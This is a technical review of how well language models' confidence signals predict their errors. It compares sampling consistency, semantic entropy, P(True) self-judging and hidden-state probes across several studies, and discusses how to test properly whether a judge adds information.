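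The potential gain looks large. If GPT 5.4 judged its own scores for basketball games from around 2013 as well as it judged the scores that the researchers proposed, 87% of the answers it accepted would be right, compared with 19% of those it rejected. But the researchers created the wrong scores in this test by changing right scores by up to ten points. A wrong score that the model generates is already plausible by the model's own estimate, so the model will probably reject it less often. Davidson and colleagues define a version of the gap for a model's own answers, but their experiments measure judgments of answers that someone else proposes.

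Even a gap on the model's own answers would not prove that judging adds information beyond sampling consistency. A model that has only partly memorized a score may well give a different one each time, and that variation would already reveal the uncertainty. More reasoning doesn't obviously help either. Averaged over the three kinds of fact, moving GPT 5.4 from low to medium reasoning effort raised its acceptance of right answers from 82% to 90% but lowered its rejection of wrong ones from 64% to 61%, so most of the change was a greater tendency to accept answers.

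### Why comparing two AUROCs does not settle it

Researchers often compute one AUROC for sampling consistency and another for the judge, then report which is higher. This comparison can't show whether a judge with a lower AUROC adds information to consistency. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are right, and consistency is either high or low. The high-consistency group has 450 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the low-consistency group has 150 right and 300 wrong. Consistency alone has an AUROC of 0.75.

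One judge simply follows consistency. It accepts 90% of the answers in the high group and 50% in the low group, whether they are right or wrong. Another judge accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones within each group. Over the whole set, the two judges have identical records:

| Judge | Accepts, right answers | Accepts, wrong answers | AUROC alone | AUROC with consistency | Information added |
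|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows consistency | 80% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 bits |
| Separates within groups | 80% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.026 bits |

Comparing 0.60 with 0.75 could not distinguish these judges. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme version of this problem in research on what a language model's internal layers encode. A layer might hold information only about the cases that a simple baseline gets wrong. Because those cases are rare, the layer alone would score worse than the baseline, even though it holds exactly the information the baseline lacks.

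A judge with a higher AUROC than the baseline is more informative, and if the baseline already ranks answers as well as any function of S could, the judge must be using information that S lacks. For example, *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's AUROC as a judge of database queries was 0.094 higher than self-consistency's (95% interval 0.029 to 0.155). But this difference doesn't show how much better the two signals would do together, or whether the samples are still worth generating.

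### The design of a sound test

Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a new blood test improves on what doctors already know about a patient. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, explain that the right comparison is between a model with the established predictors and a model with those predictors plus the new one. Such models are called nested, because the larger contains the smaller. For agreement, they could be two logistic regressions:

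baseline: log-odds of being right = a + f(S)

expanded: log-odds of being right = a + f(S) + b × L

Here f is a flexible curve and L is the judge's log-odds for the answer, or 1 for "accepted" and 0 for "rejected". If b is zero, the judge adds nothing that this regression can use. In the example with 840 accepted answers, the odds of being right are 6 to 1 after acceptance and 1 to 1 after rejection, so b is ln 6, or about 1.79. A judge can be good at one level of consistency and bad at another, so letting b vary with S is safer.

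A researcher fits both regressions on one part of the data and compares their log loss on the rest. (Log loss is the average of −log of the probability a regression gave to the actual outcome.) The reduction in log loss estimates the added information, in bits if the logarithms are base 2. All answers to the same question should go into the same part of the data, because otherwise a regression can be tested on questions it was fitted on.

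Hewitt and colleagues use this design and call the result conditional "usable" information, meaning information that a chosen family of functions can extract. The restriction is necessary because, by ordinary mutual information, an encrypted document is as informative about its topic as the plain text. Similarly, a factual question and its proposed answer already determine whether the answer is right, so no signal could add anything for a reader with unlimited knowledge. A test of this kind supports the more modest claim that a simple regression predicts errors better with both the vote count and P(True) than with the vote count alone.

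Vickers and colleagues recommend testing a new predictor inside the regression, rather than applying a standard significance test to the difference between the two regressions' AUROCs. In their simulations with 500 cases, predictions were scored on the same data used to fit the regressions. When the new predictor truly helped, a likelihood-ratio test of the regressions detected the improvement in about 90% of simulations, while the AUROC test detected it in 36%. They recommend using the AUROCs, computed on separate data, only to describe the size of the improvement. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* notes that even a clearly significant predictor may barely raise the AUROC when the baseline is already strong.

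A fair test must also evaluate every signal on the same answers and labels. The judge's prompt must leave out the samples, because otherwise the verdict could simply reflect how many of them match. Each signal should first be recalibrated on the fitting data. Suppose accuracy hardly changes between two and seven matching samples out of ten but rises steeply from eight to ten. A linear baseline will fit this badly, and P(True) may then improve the prediction only because it follows the curve. Estimating accuracy separately for each number of matching samples removes this false gain.

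Compute must also be equal, since the compute used for a verdict could generate more samples instead. Suppose a model repeats half of its answers 90% of the time, and those answers are right 90% of the time. It repeats the other half 50% of the time, and those are right 50% of the time. If five further samples all match an answer, the chance that it is right is 88%. Now add a judge that has no other information and outputs "True" with a probability equal to the rate at which the model repeats the answer. If it outputs "False", the chance drops to 82%. The verdict adds information to the five samples, but a sixth sample would have added exactly as much. The baseline should therefore get as many extra samples as the verdict's compute could generate, which may be several for a reasoning judge.

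### Controls and common mistakes

In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested whether semantic entropy, computed from a small model's samples, could be used to decide when to pass a question to a larger model. Several of their mistakes and controls also apply directly to agreement.

Their most useful control is question difficulty. On a set of invented arithmetic problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations scored 0.839 and 0.830 without calling a model. On GSM8K, however, entropy reached 0.871 against 0.649 for difficulty, even though difficulty was measured by the number of steps in the official solution, which a deployed system wouldn't have. A judge could likewise look informative by rejecting answers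 to questions that seem hard, without assessing the answers.

Passing a question on can also be most useful at middling difficulty, when the question is hard for the small model but not for the large one. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore also score each question by the outcomes of other questions of similar difficulty, and require a signal to beat whichever version of the baseline does better.

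The paper concludes from the arithmetic results that entropy was only tracking difficulty, but its evidence doesn't establish this. The conclusion rests on comparing separate AUROCs, and two signals can have the same AUROC while making different mistakes. The paper also cites a rank correlation of 0.657 between entropy and difficulty, which leaves much of the variation unshared. Adding entropy to a baseline regression that already included difficulty would have tested the claim directly. A study of agreement should likewise include difficulty and answer length in the baseline before adding agreement.

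How well a measure performs also depends on what it is used to predict. On the same GSM8K data, entropy's AUROC was 0.871 for predicting whether the small model was wrong but 0.734 for predicting whether the large model would fix the error. A study of judging that measures whether accuracy improves after the model revises its rejected answers may similarly confuse how well the model judges with how well it revises.

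Small differences in AUROC are often noise. The arithmetic AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 came from the same models and the same 96 questions, and only the random samples changed, so Pishehvar and colleagues don't interpret differences below 0.04. The judge that separates answers within groups, in the example above, improves the AUROC by about that much. Scoring both regressions on the same samples removes some of the noise, but a study with a hundred questions could still miss such a judge or find one by chance. In a pilot with 15 questions, a signal based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.857 for the small model's errors, but with 96 questions its AUROC was 0.43, worse than chance.

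A benchmark may also leave little room for improvement. Even a perfect rule for passing arithmetic questions on to the large model would have beaten the large model alone by only 2.1 percentage points. To check for this problem with agreement, one can count the wrong answers at each level of consistency before running the judge. If 99% of the fully consistent answers are right, the judge's verdict can add at most 0.08 bits of information about whether one of those answers is right.

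More samples don't always make a stronger baseline. On GSM8K, entropy had an AUROC of 0.791 with three samples, 0.865 with five and 0.862 with ten. Ten samples also made the whole procedure cost about 39% more than sending every question to the large model. A study that compares ten samples with five samples plus a verdict should therefore also report five samples alone. Otherwise, the verdict might seem as useful as five more samples when those samples added nothing.

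Errors in marking can distort all of these comparisons. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, the program searched only the last sentence of each reply for the answer, so it marked replies that gave the answer earlier as wrong. In a small check, marking the full reply raised the larger model's accuracy from 12% to 28%. With labels like the original ones, a judge that correctly accepted replies with earlier answers would seem to be accepting errors.

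A signal can be useful even if combining it with another gives worse results. When Pishehvar and colleagues combined entropy and the token-probability signal with equal weights, the AUROC on the arithmetic problems fell from 0.830 to 0.752 in one run and from 0.867 to 0.759 in the other. The token-probability signal ranked answers slightly backwards, so giving it equal weight was bound to make the results worse. A fitted regression could give it a negative weight, or a weight near zero if the reversal was only noise. On GSM8K, equal weighting slightly improved the prediction of which questions the large model would fix, from 0.734 to 0.749, so weights need to be fitted separately for each model and type of question.

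## Direct comparisons and combined scores

When a model picks an answer from a list, the probabilities it assigns to the options provide a confidence signal without extra computation. Phalod tested whether asking the model to check its pick gives a better signal. The five open models tested are small by current standards: Phi-2, TinyLlama-1.1B, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which was trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model. They answered questions from ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test, and from a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

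### Judging against answer likelihood

Phalod scored each listed option by the sum (LL-SUM) or average (LL-AVG) of its tokens' log-probabilities, then converted the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 over the options. The model's answer is the most probable option, rather than text it writes itself, and the confidence is that option's probability. The two rules can pick different answers. For example, if a two-token option has a total log-probability of −4 and a six-token option has −6, summing gives the short option a probability of 0.88. Averaging gives scores of −2 and −1, so the long option gets a probability of 0.73.

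Phalod's judging signal was the same model's P(True) for the answer that LL-AVG picked. The table gives results for the default judging prompt. Accuracy is for LL-AVG's picks, and the other cells give AUROC, then AURC (lower is better).

| Test and model | Accuracy | LL-AVG | Judge | LL-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC: Phi-2 | 53.4% | 0.547 / 0.427 | 0.759 / 0.275 | 0.693 / 0.233 |
| ARC: Qwen-1.5B | 49.2% | 0.557 / 0.472 | 0.765 / 0.298 | 0.693 / 0.273 |
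| ARC: Qwen-7B | 60.2% | 0.555 / 0.364 | 0.886 / 0.143 | 0.753 / 0.154 |
| ARC: TinyLlama | 27.9% | 0.484 / 0.731 | 0.525 / 0.700 | 0.537 / 0.714 |
| ARC: DeepSeek | 27.8% | 0.511 / 0.722 | 0.463 / 0.751 | 0.533 / 0.724 |
| TruthfulQA: Phi-2 | 46.8% | 0.590 / 0.478 | 0.608 / 0.465 | 0.659 / 0.410 |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen-1.5B | 43.9% | 0.611 / 0.488 | 0.548 / 0.543 | 0.634 / 0.508 |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen-7B | 52.9% | 0.593 / 0.416 | 0.667 / 0.371 | 0.742 / 0.266 |
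| TruthfulQA: TinyLlama | 26.5% | 0.562 / 0.691 | 0.363 / 0.807 | 0.503 / 0.782 |
| TruthfulQA: DeepSeek | 40.1% | 0.614 / 0.514 | 0.494 / 0.605 | 0.578 / 0.581 |

On ARC, the judge looks much stronger than LL-AVG. For Qwen-7B it raises the AUROC by 0.331 (95% interval 0.293 to 0.369), but LL-AVG was barely better than chance there. LL-SUM is a harder baseline and closer to sampling consistency. If one sampled replies at temperature 1 and kept only those that reproduced a listed option, each option's share would roughly approach its LL-SUM probability. Qwen-7B's judge clearly beats LL-SUM on AUROC, 0.886 to 0.753, but is only slightly better on AURC, where it scores 0.143 against 0.154 (lower is better). Phalod computed intervals only for the comparison with LL-AVG, so the small AURC difference could be noise.

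For Phi-2 and Qwen-1.5B on ARC, the judge has the better AUROC and LL-SUM has the better AURC. One likely reason is that the two signals scored different answers, since LL-SUM ranks its own picks. With Phi-2, LL-SUM's error rate was 32.7% on the 80% of answers in which it was most confident. Even if the other 20% were all wrong, its overall accuracy would be 53.8%, compared with 53.4% for LL-AVG. Its actual accuracy is probably several points higher. Because AURC also depends on accuracy, these numbers can't show which signal ranks the same answers better.

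The judge does much worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Qwen-7B's judge beats LL-AVG there but falls well short of LL-SUM, and the gap is largest when the user accepts few errors. At an error rate of at most 20%, Qwen-7B can answer 35% of the questions using LL-SUM as the confidence score, but under 1% using the judge. On ARC, the judge has the advantage. At an error rate of at most 10%, Qwen-7B can answer 46% of the questions using the judge, compared with 33% using LL-SUM.

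TinyLlama's AUROC on TruthfulQA is 0.363, well below chance, so reversing its verdicts would give 0.637, which is better than LL-AVG's 0.562. But you would need marked answers to similar questions to know that the verdicts should be reversed, since the same model's verdicts on ARC were slightly better than chance.

The DeepSeek results are hard to interpret because Phalod did not let this reasoning model reason when answering or judging, and it did little better than guessing on ARC, where questions usually have four options. On TruthfulQA, changing only the opening sentence of the judging prompt raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620, from well below LL-AVG to slightly above it. On ARC, the same change shifted no model's AUROC by more than 0.026.

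Phalod's study has no baseline that uses actual samples or semantic entropy, and it covers only multiple-choice questions. It also never combines the judge with either likelihood score, so it doesn't test whether the judge adds anything to those scores.

### Averaging a verdict with the samples

In the audit *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, the rank correlation between self-consistency and the correctness of the majority answer never exceeded 0.6, so adding a second signal could improve predictions of correctness.

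An early attempt to supply one is BSDetector, which Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness*, tested on two OpenAI models of that time. Both authors worked at Cleanlab, a company that sells software for detecting unreliable AI output. The method first takes the model's answer at temperature 0. It then draws five more answers at temperature 1, with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and compares each with the original:

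similarity = 0.8 × (1 − probability of contradiction) + 0.2 × (1 if the answers match exactly, otherwise 0)

A small language model estimates the probability of contradiction. The average similarity over the five samples is the consistency score. Next, the model has to say whether the original answer is correct, incorrect or uncertain, and then has to choose again after the question "Are you really sure?" These replies count as 1, 0 and 0.5, and their average is the judging score. The final confidence is

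confidence = 0.7 × consistency score + 0.3 × judging score

The AUROCs for GPT-3.5 Turbo were:

| Task | Samples alone | Judge alone | Both, samples without reasoning | Full BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.927 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.792 | 0.817 |

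With the older Text-Davinci-003, the judge alone scored between 0.521 and 0.653, and the full method between 0.743 and 0.936.

The difference between the first and last columns overstates the judge's contribution, because the samples-only baseline also lacks the reasoning prompt and the exact-match term. The column for samples without reasoning is a fairer comparison, since it differs from samples alone only in the judge and the exact-match term. It averages 0.794, compared with 0.651 for samples alone. In another of Chen and Mueller's tests, removing the exact-match term from the full method lowered the score by 0.04 on average. If the contributions add up, the judge added about 0.10. TriviaQA is the best sign that the two signals complement each other, since the combination scores about 0.10 above either alone.

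Even this estimate may not apply to models that reason before they answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave its original answers without the reasoning prompt, and only 47% of those on GSM8K were right. The judge had to write an explanation before its verdict, so it could catch errors by working through the problem. A model that had reasoned from the start would have avoided many of these errors.

### Weighting the vote

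Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, isolate the judge's contribution better. They sample several reasoned solutions to a problem, obtain a confidence for each, and hold a weighted vote. The weight of solution i is

weight = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σ over all solutions of exp(cⱼ / T)

where cᵢ is the confidence, such as P(True), and T controls how much differences in confidence matter. A very large T gives a plain majority vote, while a T near zero hands the decision to the single most confident solution.

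Suppose three solutions reach answer A, with P(True) of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, and two reach B, with 0.97 and 0.96. A wins with 58% of the weight at T = 1, but B wins with 78% at T = 0.05. Models tend to give their solutions similar P(True) values, so the choice of T matters. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T for each model and type of confidence on a tenth of the questions. This tuning requires answers marked as right or wrong, which a plain vote does not need.

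They tested nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on GSM8K, the harder MATH problems, the exam questions of MMLU-Pro and the reasoning tasks of Big-Bench-Hard. The plain and weighted votes used the same solutions. These are averages over all models and tasks for votes with ten solutions:

| Source of confidence | Relative gain in accuracy | Solutions a plain vote needs to match it | Right solution scores higher |
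|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 1.1% | 18.6 | 62.3% |
| Probability of the generated text | 0.8% | 14.6 | 59.0% |
| Stated score, 0 to 100 | 0.4% | 14.4 | 56.1% |
| Stated verdict, 0 or 1 | 0.2% | 11.1 | 52.2% |

P(True) therefore improves the vote the most. The reduction in samples looks much larger than the gain in accuracy because votes after the first ten add little accuracy. A relative gain of 1.1% would raise an accuracy of 70% to 70.8%, but a plain vote needed almost twice as many solutions to match that gain.

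The last column compares right and wrong solutions to the same question, so question difficulty can't explain a success rate above 50%. A judge could still reach 62.3% by favouring the most common answer, but giving that answer extra weight would never change the winner of a vote. The gain in accuracy must therefore come from information that isn't in the vote count.

Some of the information in the model's confidence seems to come from the written reasoning. Two human evaluators, who saw neither the model's confidence nor the right answers, read 90 solutions to questions on which the plain and weighted votes disagreed. They found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the solutions with relatively low P(True) and in 33% of those with relatively high P(True). Low confidence was associated with skipped calculations and with final answers that weren't among the options. A plain vote doesn't use these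 signs because it only counts final answers.

Calibration poorly predicted how much a signal would improve the vote. The stated verdict had the lowest calibration error after rescaling, 0.005 against 0.030 for P(True), but improved the vote least. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A signal that scores every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

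These gains in the accuracy of the winning answer don't show that the winner's share of a weighted vote predicts correctness better than its share of a plain vote.

### Combining samples with the generator's own probabilities

Other combined scores use no judge at all. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply an uncertainty based on the answer's token probabilities by the average dissimilarity between the answer and the other samples:

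uncertainty = token-based uncertainty × average of (1 − similarity to each sample)

They score the result by the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for always rejecting the worst ones first. Averaged over four question-answering datasets, the ratios for three open models without instruction tuning were:

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
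|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.397 | 0.482 | 0.479 |
| Similarity among the samples | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.543 |
| Perplexity | 0.532 | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| Perplexity × dissimilarity | 0.571 | 0.613 | 0.647 |

The product beats the similarity of the samples by 0.10 to 0.15. Part of this gain comes from comparing the samples with the given answer instead of with one another, which Vashurin and colleagues found to work better. The product beats perplexity alone, which needs no extra samples, by only 0.02 to 0.04. A study that adds a judge to a set of samples should therefore include token probabilities in its baseline wherever they are available, because they may already provide much of the information that the samples lack.

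Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tried the same method on Llama 3.2 3B with ten samples per question. They conclude that it is the most reliable overall of the methods they tested. But compared with the answer's probability alone, its AUROC was only slightly higher on yes/no questions (0.687 versus 0.673) and SQuAD (0.844 versus 0.836), the same on TriviaQA (0.841), and lower on GSM8K (0.786 versus 0.838).

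Hobelsberger and colleagues also combined stated confidence with sampling. The model answered five times and stated a confidence each time, and the combined score was the majority answer's share of the total stated confidence. On GSM8K, this reached an AUROC of 0.736, against 0.548 for a single stated confidence. Most of that improvement could come from the sampling, but they give no result for sampling alone on GSM8K. Sampling alone did better than the combination on SQuAD (0.758 against 0.746) and TriviaQA (0.793 against 0.690). This comparison is rough because the methods scored somewhat different answers and measured consistency in different ways.

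### When all the samples agree

The choice of formula determines whether a second signal can help detect a repeated error. If every sample matches the answer, the average dissimilarity in CoCoA is zero, so the product is also zero, however improbable the answer's tokens were. (Real similarity scores may fall slightly short of 1, which makes the product very small rather than zero.) The score that divides up stated confidence likewise gives the majority answer all of the confidence when all five answers agree, so the score is 1 even if the model said "40%" every time. The winner's share of Taubenfeld and colleagues' weighted vote would also be 1.

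In all these formulas, the second signal matters only when the samples disagree, and they mostly agree when the model repeats an error. BSDetector avoids this problem by adding the two signals in a weighted sum. If an answer matches all five samples but the judge rejects it twice, its confidence is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. If another answer matches three samples and contradicts two, but the judge accepts it twice, its confidence is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72, so it ranks slightly above the rejected answer.

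Vashurin and colleagues found that multiplying their two signals worked better across their tasks than adding them. That result concerns token probabilities and averages over all kinds of error, so multiplying may not be best for a judge meant to catch repeated errors.

### Finding faulty lines in code

In programming, the better signal depends on the task. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs and tried to predict which lines were wrong. When a program failed its tests, they mostly used stronger models to find a small repair that passed, and counted the lines the repair changed as wrong.

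For the sampling signal, they generated five more programs and computed how often each part of a line survived in them. For the judging signal, the model reasoned about its program and then stated a confidence for every line. Over all the tasks, the judge's AUROC was 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for Qwen, and sampling scored 0.72 for both. These similar totals hide large differences between the sets of problems:

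| Problems | GPT-4o: judge | GPT-4o: samples | Qwen: judge | Qwen: samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| MBPP+ | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| RepoCod | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Judging worked better on the three sets of self-contained exercises, while sampling worked better on RepoCod, whose functions come from real GitHub projects. (The 0.94 is less reliable than it looks because it is based on only 24 faulty programs.) A developer could use this pattern to choose a signal for each kind of task. Gros and Devanbu don't test the two together, so we don't know whether combining them would work better than sampling alone on RepoCod or judging alone on the exercises.

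### What a verdict costs

A verdict can require very little extra compute if the model gives it immediately after its solution. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' method, the model has already processed the question and the solution, so it reads about 20 more tokens and produces one. They put the length of the added prompt at under 5% of the question and reasoning. Ten solutions with verdicts therefore take no more compute than about 10.5 without. A plain vote needed 18.6 solutions to reach the same accuracy, so the method saves compute even after counting the verdicts. This saving depends on access to token probabilities and on reusing the model's stored computations, which not every provider allows.

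Judges that reason before each verdict use much more compute. BSDetector makes seven extra calls to the model, five for samples and two for verdicts, so a fair baseline would be sampling alone with seven samples. Chen and Mueller claim that sampling alone remains worse even with twice as many samples, but the results they cite are for BSDetector itself with ten samples instead of five. Its AUROC changed by between −0.003 and +0.033, so two more samples probably wouldn't have closed the gap, but they didn't run the seven-sample baseline that would settle the question.

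In the code study, judging and sampling required similar numbers of tokens. GPT-4o used 432 tokens on average to rate the lines of a program. Its programs averaged about 111 tokens, so sampling five more would take around 560. Sampling has a speed advantage because a system can generate all the samples at once, whereas judging can't start until the answer is available.

### The comparisons side by side

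None of the six studies in the table compares agreement with all four of sampling consistency, semantic entropy, stated confidence and P(True) in one model. Taubenfeld and colleagues come closest to testing added value, because they add P(True) and stated confidence to the same votes, but they don't include semantic entropy.

| Study | Models | Task | Baseline | Gain from judging | Added value tested? |
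|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalod | Five open models, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Multiple-choice science and misconceptions | Summed answer likelihood | Qwen-7B AUROC: +0.133 on ARC, −0.075 on TruthfulQA | No |
| Chen and Mueller | Text-Davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Maths, common sense, trivia | Five samples without reasoning | AUROC +0.06 to +0.29 for the whole method; perhaps 0.10 from the judge | Partly; other changes made at the same time |
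| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Nine open models, 2 to 123 billion parameters | Maths, exams, reasoning | Plain vote with equally many samples | Accuracy +1.1% (relative) with ten samples | Yes, for choosing an answer |
| Vashurin and colleagues | Three open models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Question answering | Similarity among samples | No judge; token probabilities help by 0.10 to 0.15 | Only for token probabilities |
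| Hobelsberger and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | SQuAD, TriviaQA | Similarity among five samples | AUROC −0.01 and −0.10 with stated confidence | No; the answers differ |
| Gros and Devanbu | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Faulty lines of code | Five samples | AUROC +0.03 and −0.01 | No |

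## Wrong answers that the model both repeats and endorses

If a model says "Sydney" in every sample when asked for the capital of Australia, sampling gives no warning of the error, so a judge could help most in such cases. If about half of these unanimous answers are right, a perfect judge would add nearly one bit of information per answer.

The argument against relying on the judge is that the same model generated the answer. If the model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it draws on the same false belief when it judges the answer. For a question with one right answer, a perfectly coherent model that generates "Sydney" with probability 0.95 also gives it a P(True) of 0.95. The model would then be most confident when judging the errors that sampling misses.

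Each argument may hold for a different kind of error. A model might answer "Sydney" because the city is often mentioned alongside Australia, although its training text also gives Canberra as the capital. Asking directly whether Sydney is the capital could then lead the model to use the correct information. But if most of the training text contains the falsehood, the model may have no better information to use. How much the judge helps therefore depends on how many of the repeated answers are wrong and how many of those it rejects.

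### How often agreed answers are wrong

For the audit *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course asked a model each of their assigned questions 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers. The models were GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between the size of the majority and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

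The table shows the results on GPQA, where one "result" is one participant's 50 samples for one question. The third column is the product of the first two.

| Model | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong majority among these | Agreed and wrong, of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, three groups | 59–67% | 36–43% | 22–29% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 59% | 28% | 17% |
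| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 37% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than mini. Its majority answer was wrong in 52% of results, and about seven in ten of those wrong answers had at least 80% agreement, compared with about four in ten for nano. Sampling was therefore least effective at revealing the largest model's errors.

Many of these errors recurred when different people wrote the prompt. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked the question, meaning that at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were right. An average of only 2.5 participants asked each model the same question, so this is limited evidence that the errors persist across prompts.

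Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options. When the audit shuffled the options for 48 questions, mini's majority answer kept the same content across orders for only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. So an answer can be stable over 50 samples but change when the options move. Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Chance, memorised answer letters or a marking error could explain this fall. A preference for certain letters can't explain it by itself, because the right answers were evenly spread over the letters in the original order. The audit also found some questions that seemed ambiguous or mislabelled, which would inflate the count of confident errors.

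GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and doesn't reason at length before it answers. A smaller check used ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the agreed answers were wrong. Opus's overall accuracy of 58% is low for a frontier model of 2026, so faulty labels or the set-up may account for some of these errors.

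### Why wrong samples agree

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used the audit's data to ask how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from a stable preference for a particular answer. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who compared stated and internal confidence.) They estimated each question's preferences from the other participants' results and simulated independent samples from them. Their measure is

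φ = agreement in the simulation / agreement observed

where both terms are averages over results with a wrong majority. Suppose that other participants' samples for a question choose one wrong option 70% of the time. Independent draws would then give a wrong majority with about 70% agreement. If the observed agreement is 78%, φ is 0.90.

On GPQA, φ was between 0.81 and 0.93, so stable preferences reproduced most of the agreement. On AIME, φ was lower, between 0.59 and 0.78. A simulation that spread the wrong samples evenly over the wrong answers reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement over the two benchmarks. On many questions, therefore, most of the samples give the same wrong answer rather than scattered guesses.

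If the preferences vary from one participant's results to the next, that could account for the rest of the agreement on AIME. One plausible reason they would vary is that participants wrote their own prompts, and different wordings may have favoured different wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues also tested five open models under a fixed procedure, and φ was about 1 in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. This fits the explanation, but they warn that the models and the procedure both changed, so the data can't show which change mattered.

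If stable preferences cause the agreement, drawing more samples from the same prompt only measures the preference more precisely. Rewording the prompt, for example by asking the model to judge the answer, or reordering the options might expose a fragile answer. Using a larger model may not help either. Zhang and colleagues report that, in Tan and colleagues' work, self-consistent errors did not become less frequent as models grew, and all four families of detection methods did not work well on them.

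### Common misconceptions and signals inside the model

TruthfulQA is a useful test because models tend to assert its misconceptions confidently. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it to compare output signals with probes of a model's hidden states. They gave each model questions paired with true or false answers from the dataset and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They then trained a probe on some of these labeled answers and tested it on answers to other questions.

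The probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 open models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. In an analysis with five samples per prompt, semantic entropy did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58 compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for the probes. Average entropy was 0.115 for incorrect answers and 0.060 for correct ones, so the incorrect answers varied slightly more, but not enough for entropy to identify them reliably.

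For four of the models, Cho and colleagues also report P(True) and a probe trained without any true/false labels, which looks for a direction in the hidden states that behaves consistently over pairs of contrasting statements:

| Model | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Probe without labels | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
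| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

If the samples come from the question alone, semantic entropy can't rank a question's true and false answers, because they all get the same entropy. P(True) doesn't have this limitation, since it scores the supplied answer directly.

P(True) fails specifically on the misconceptions. In a separate comparison using the same prompt on four datasets, Qwen2 7B's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.95 on science questions (SciQ), 0.93 on fact-checking (FEVER) and 0.925 on common-sense questions (CSQA), but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA. A probe-like method reached 0.93 on TruthfulQA. The model could therefore judge answers well in general, but not when they contained the kind of error that sampling also misses. This supports the argument that the judge shares the generator's false beliefs. The result also agrees with Phalod's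 finding that self-verification works much less well on TruthfulQA than on school science.

The probe's success doesn't prove that the model "knows" the answer is false. The probe learns from labelled examples, which P(True) doesn't get, and it might also learn to recognise what popular myths have in common. Cho and colleagues rule out simple cues such as length, which gave an AUROC of only 0.54, and the probe still worked on reworded answers. Those checks don't rule out that the probe recognises myths, because a myth keeps its meaning when it is reworded.

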